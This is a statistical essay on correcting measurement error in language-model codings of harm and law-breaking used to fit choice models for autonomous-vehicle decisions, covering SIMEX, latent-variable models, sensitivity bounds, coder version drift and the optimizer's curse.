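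Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) requires only the variance of the error. It adds noise to the codes, refits the choice model at several noise levels, fits a curve to the estimated weights and extends it back to zero error. In the linear example with a true weight of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the naive weight is 0.80. Doubling the error variance gives 0.67 and tripling it gives 0.57. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.97 at zero error. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) describes the same procedure for a logit. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) describes SIMEX as only approximately consistent, so some bias can remain however large the sample is.

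The corrected estimate also depends on the error variance the researcher assumes. If the true error variance were 0.5 and the researcher assumed 0.25, the naive weight would be 0.67 and SIMEX would raise it only to 0.79. Half the variance of A − B is a natural estimate of the error variance, but it leaves out any error that the codings share. A choice model with several noisy attributes is even harder to correct. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) found very little work on using SIMEX for more than one variable at a time. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) tested a related method for a noisy score that a researcher cuts into levels, such as "none", "minor" and "severe". The method roughly halved the naive bias in simulations modelled on body-mass index and obesity.

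### Treating harm as a latent variable

A latent-variable choice model treats the true harm in each scene as unknown and the codes as noisy measurements of it. Transport researchers have used such models for years, including Lorenzo Varela and colleagues in the Stockholm study of reported and calculated travel times. For one scene with codes A and B, the likelihood is

∫ f(A | X) × f(B | X) × f(X) × [product of P(choice | X) over everyone who judged the scene] dX

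The program goes through every possible pair of true harm values for the two manoeuvres, counts each pair according to how well it fits the codes and the choices, and searches for the weights that make all the data most probable. This approach uses the logit and can include several noisy attributes, so it is the most natural fit for a moral choice model. Jerzak and Jessee treat this kind of joint estimation as the best available method when it is feasible.

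Treating true harm as a latent variable requires strong assumptions. The researcher has to choose a distribution for true harm and for the errors, fix the scale with one of the codings, and assume that the errors are independent of each other and of everything else that affects the choice. When many respondents judge each scene, say 50, their choices can also outweigh its two codes, and the estimate of "harm" will then reflect whatever led people to reject the manoeuvre. The Brisbane commuting model may have adjusted travel times in this way. Estimating each scene's harm once with the choices and once without them would show how much the choices change it.

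### Trying a range of error sizes

If a team can't defend any single assumption about its errors, it can try several and report all the results. Take the naive weights from the two-attribute example, 0.75 on harm and 0.625 on law-breaking. The linear formulas give the true weights for each assumed error variance in the harm codes:

| Assumed error variance | Harm | Law-breaking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
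| 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 3.3 |

In the earlier decision, braking caused one more unit of harm and crossing involved 1.5 more units of law-breaking, so the vehicle should cross if the ratio is above 1.5. The ratio is above 1.5 when the error variance is above 0.125. The team then only needs to know whether errors make up more than a tenth of the variance of its harm codes, which people could check.

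The same approach works for a shared bias. In the example where the instrument gave weights of −1 on harm and +0.30 on law-breaking, suppose the coder adds *b* steps of harm for each step of law-breaking. The true weight on law-breaking is then 0.30 − *b*, which is negative if *b* is above 0.30. The apparent liking for illegal manoeuvres therefore disappears if the coder exaggerates their harm by even a third of a step.

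Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, whose work Egami and Shin summarise, calculate bounds of this kind from the codes of several language models. The bounds hold however the models' errors depend on each other, but calculating them requires outside information about each model's accuracy. Wide bounds are frustrating for an engineer who needs one number, but reporting them is more honest than reporting a precise weight that relies on an unchecked assumption that the models' errors are independent.

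If a study can't collect human codes, a sensible plan is to use models from several developers, fit a latent-variable model or the corrected equations, and then vary the assumed size of the shared bias. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Random error | Bias shared by all codings | Fit with a multinomial logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coding as an instrument | Two codings with independent errors | Removes it | Remains | Poor; designed for linear models |
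| Code of a similar text as an instrument | Many similar situations with independent errors | Removes it | Remains | Poor; designed for linear models |
| Corrected equations | A second coding or another instrument | Removes most of it if classical and moderate | Remains | Good; tested with one noisy personal characteristic |
| Three or more codings of a categorical attribute | Independent mistakes, given the truth and measured features | Removes misclassification | Remains unless measured features explain it | Possible, but needs adapting for several attributes and options |
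| Bias formula | A false-positive rate or the counts behind a share | Removes most of it if small | Covered only if human labels supply the rate | Poor; derived for linear regression |
| SIMEX | The variance of the error | Removes most of it | Remains | Usable, mainly for one noisy attribute |
| Latent-variable choice model | Two or more codings and assumed distributions | Removes it if the model is right | Remains | Good, but demanding to estimate |
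| Sensitivity bounds | A plausible range of error sizes | Gives a range of weights | Gives a range if the team includes it | Good; the team refits the model for each assumption |

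## Do biased weights matter if the deployed system uses the same coder?

A team has a good case for keeping the naive weights if the same coder model will also code later situations. These weights already account for that coder's mistakes, so they can predict choices from its codes better than the true weights would. Correcting the weights also takes work and makes them less precise.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

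In the two-attribute example, people's true weights are 1 on harm and 0.5 on law-breaking, and noise in the harm codes changes them to naive weights of 0.75 and 0.625. Replacing true harm with its best guess, 0.75W₁ + 0.125X₂, gives these naive weights, where W₁ is the harm code and X₂ is law-breaking.

In a linear regression, coding error adds 0.19 to the variance of the prediction error if the team uses the naive weights, and 0.25 if it applies the true weights directly to the codes.

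In the earlier decision, braking causes one more unit of harm and crossing involves 1.5 more units of law-breaking. If these differences come from the codes, the true weights make the vehicle cross, and the naive weights make it brake.

Braking is more likely to be right. In these scenes the more illegal manoeuvre is usually the more harmful one too, so a code that shows the opposite is probably exaggerated. The best guess of the difference in harm is only 0.56. If the attributes and errors are normally distributed, crossing would be right in about a third of such scenes, but the codes don't show which ones.

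The same defence holds in logistic regression. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated medical prediction models with noisy measurements. When the noise was the same at fitting and in later use, the predicted probabilities were correct on average.

Even some systematic errors don't harm predictions if the deployed system uses the same coder. The coder that added 0.8 of a step of harm for every step of law-breaking produced weights of −1 on harm and +0.3 on law-breaking, which seem to show that people like breaking the law. These weights still predict choices well when applied to that coder's own codes. But using the same coder doesn't help if it had access to people's choices, because the deployed system has to code situations before anyone has chosen.

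Some statisticians think correction can help even for pure prediction. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, accept that regressing the outcome directly on the noisy measurement is valid, but object that it discards what is known about how the true attribute affects the outcome. Using that knowledge substantially improved predictions in their experiments. *MEBoost* (2017), which presents a method for selecting variables, also found that correction reduced prediction error when the new data were noisy too. The calculation above still holds under its assumptions of a large sample and a linear model of the right form, but these results suggest testing both sets of weights on held-back choices.

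### A better sensor needs different weights

A vehicle is unlikely to use the same coder as the study. The study might send dashcam clips to a large vision-language model and wait for its answers, but the vehicle has to measure the taxi's distance and speed with its own sensors in a fraction of a second.

Suppose those sensors are perfect and the true differences are the ones in the example, +1 for harm and −1.5 for law-breaking. The measured differences are then no longer exaggerated, so crossing is right, but a vehicle with the naive weights still brakes.

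The table shows how often a vehicle would pick the wrong manoeuvre across all the scenes in this example, again assuming normal distributions. The wrong manoeuvre is the one that ranks lower under people's true weights and the true attributes.

| Weights in the vehicle | Noisy harm codes | Perfect sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Naive weights | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| True weights, applied directly to the measurements | 11.5% | 0% |
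| True weights, applied to the best guess of harm | 10.6% | 0% |

With noisy codes, the naive weights beat the true weights by less than one percentage point. Better sensors help the vehicle whichever weights it uses, but with the naive weights it still makes mistakes that the sensors could have prevented. The approach in the last row does as well as the naive weights on noisy codes and makes no such mistakes with perfect sensors.

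Luijken and colleagues measured a related effect on predicted probabilities. When measurements became more precise after the model was fitted, it ranked patients better, but its probabilities stayed much too close to the average. The median calibration slope was about 3.1, so the differences in predicted log-odds should have been about three times as large. When measurements became less precise, the slope was 0.38, so the predictions were far too extreme. The measurement noise in their study had a standard deviation of half to twice that of the true predictor. The harm codes in the example are at the mild end of this range, so a change of coder would usually have a smaller effect.

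*Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) raises the same problem for rules that assign treatments. Researchers may have only noisy measurements during a study, while doctors who later use the rule have accurate ones. The paper describes this as predicting across domains, which also describes the vehicle's situation well.

### The same coder in different traffic

Using the same coder isn't enough if the situations change. In the example, harm and law-breaking have a correlation of 0.5, as they might in ordinary traffic. In a set of dilemmas, the correlation might be −0.5, which would lower the naive weight on law-breaking from 0.625 to 0.375.

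The codes are again +1 for harm and −1.5 for law-breaking. Among the dilemmas, the legal manoeuvre is usually more dangerous, so the best guess of the difference in harm is 0.94 instead of 0.56. Braking is now worse by 0.94 − 0.75 = 0.19, so the vehicle should cross. The right decision has reversed, even though the codes, the coder and people's values are the same.

The same coder shrinks the weight on a yes-or-no attribute much more when the attribute is rare. Suppose a team uses the earlier coder with 95% accuracy, fits the weights to clips in which half the manoeuvres are illegal, and then applies them in traffic where only 5% are illegal. The fitted weight on illegality would be 0.90 times the true weight, but about 0.50 times the true weight would predict best from the coder's output in that traffic.

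More severe situations can cause the opposite problem. In the one-attribute example, the harm codes had a reliability of 0.80. If harm varies twice as widely in emergencies and the coder's error stays the same, the reliability rises to 0.94. A vehicle that keeps the weight estimated in ordinary traffic then gives harm too little weight in emergencies.

A team that knows how deployment will differ can reweight its clips to resemble the new traffic and refit the model. It can't do this for kinds of scenes missing from its clips.

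### When the model changes

Developers replace language models within months, but a car may stay on the road for fifteen years. The best evidence on how a new version changes scores comes from studies of peer review and essay marking.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. With the same papers and prompt, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. The versions still ranked papers similarly. The two Opus versions' rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, so a check based only on correlation would have missed most of the change.

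A shift like that would matter a lot for a yes-or-no attribute. Suppose crossing is dangerous in 20% of scenes and the old version flags exactly those. The new version flags those and another 30% of scenes, all safe. Only two in five flags are now correct, so in a linear model the best weight for the new flags is 40% of the old one. A vehicle that keeps the old weight will often fail to cross when crossing is safe.

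When harm is scored on a scale, a shift that is the same for every manoeuvre cancels out when the choice model compares them, which limits what a team can learn from the usual monitoring of average scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions on the Portuguese essays and found that the average score changed by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Adjusting the average with 100 human-scored essays removed the shift, but reduced the typical error in individual scores only from 191 points to 160.

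Those remaining errors are the ones that would distort a choice model's weights. A traffic team should therefore recode a fixed set of scenes with each new version of the coder and compare the *differences* between manoeuvres across versions. It should also refit the choice model to the original choices with the new codes, which takes almost no extra work.

Keeping the same model name doesn't guarantee the same coder. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can change the safety filters or default settings behind a name, or redirect requests to another model, without any sign in the response. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that between June and August, under a fixed model version, one component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model also began refusing two questions it had previously answered. A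 team can avoid most of these changes by running an open model on its own computers and keeping copies of the model and the software.

### Picking the option that looks best

Besides predicting a choice between two given manoeuvres, a vehicle may compare dozens of possible paths and take the one with the highest utility. If the utilities contain error, it will often choose a path whose utility was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this makes the chosen option look better, on average, than it is, even when the estimate for each option is unbiased.

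Suppose ten paths are equally good and their coded utilities have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the path with the highest coded utility is overrated by about 0.77 on average. With two paths, it is overrated by about 0.28. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the 1.54 figure from an earlier paper.

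Errors that the paths share reduce the problem, because they raise or lower all the utilities together. If the errors of the ten paths correlate at 0.6, the winner is overrated by 0.49. Real differences between the paths also help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overrating as

√[V(1 − λ)] × m

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the variance in coded utilities that comes from real differences, and m is 1.54 for ten options. If the real differences also have a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the winner is overrated by 0.54. The problem fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three options spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, their 2007 correction raises the overrating from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

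Overrating the highest-scoring path doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the vehicle has no other information about the paths and measures them all equally well, that path is still the best one to pick. The problem is more serious when some options are harder to code than others. Braking is familiar and its consequences are fairly predictable, while the consequences of a swerve depend on what the cyclist and the oncoming traffic do.

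Suppose the vehicle's estimate of the utility of braking is exact, and a swerve has a true utility 0.5 lower but a coding error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The swerve looks better than braking 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overestimate of the swerve's utility in those cases, which here is 0.76. With nine such swerves and independent errors, at least one looks better than braking 79% of the time, so the vehicle usually swerves when it should brake. Adding more such swerves makes this mistake more likely.

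Smith and Winkler propose ranking options by the best guess of their true utility, which shrinks each score toward what is typical of similar options. If swerves like these are nearly always about 0.5 worse than braking, one good score for a swerve should barely change its estimated utility. The naive weights provide some of this shrinkage because they are smaller when the codes are noisy. But the amount of shrinkage suits the scenes used for estimation, each of which had two distinct manoeuvres. A set of nearly identical paths needs more, since most of their apparent differences are error.

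### Which weights for which use?

The naive weights are often good enough for predicting choices. A team can use the same coder to forecast how the next group of participants will judge another batch of clips from the same source. It can then check the forecasts against new choices and refit the model when the forecasts get worse. Luijken and colleagues recommend fitting a prediction model to measurements like those it will receive in use, even if more precise ones are available.

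Explaining what people value requires the true weights, even if the naive weights predict well. In the example, a unit of harm counts as much as 1.2 units of law-breaking under the naive weights, but people actually treat it as worth 2. A ministry that published the first figure as the public's view would misreport it. Comparing regions is also risky. Reed expected ethical goal functions to differ between regions, but naive weights could differ just because one region has more dilemmas in its clips or because the coder reads its road signs less accurately.

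We can't tell what the weights mean from how well the model predicts. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes a similar case in temperature sensing. Models trained on different sets of sensors performed equally well on standard tests but disagreed systematically once the sensors' behaviour changed.

A vehicle should generally use the true weights with its own best guess of each attribute. The naive weights mix what people value with one coder's errors, so they have to change whenever the coder does. With the true weights, a new sensor requires only a new formula for estimating harm, which engineers can fit on test scenes where they know the true harm. Using the best guesses gives the exact ranking of manoeuvres by expected utility, because utility is a weighted sum of the attributes. Predicting the share of people who would choose each manoeuvre also requires knowing how uncertain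 those guesses are.

The team could instead recode the original scenes with the vehicle's own perception system and refit the weights. This is a reasonable fallback, but ordinary dashcam clips lack the radar and other data that system would use, and the new weights would still depend on the mix of scenes.

A team has only estimates of the true weights, so it should test the vehicle's decisions across the whole range of plausible weights. More human coding would be most useful for scenes where the decision changes.
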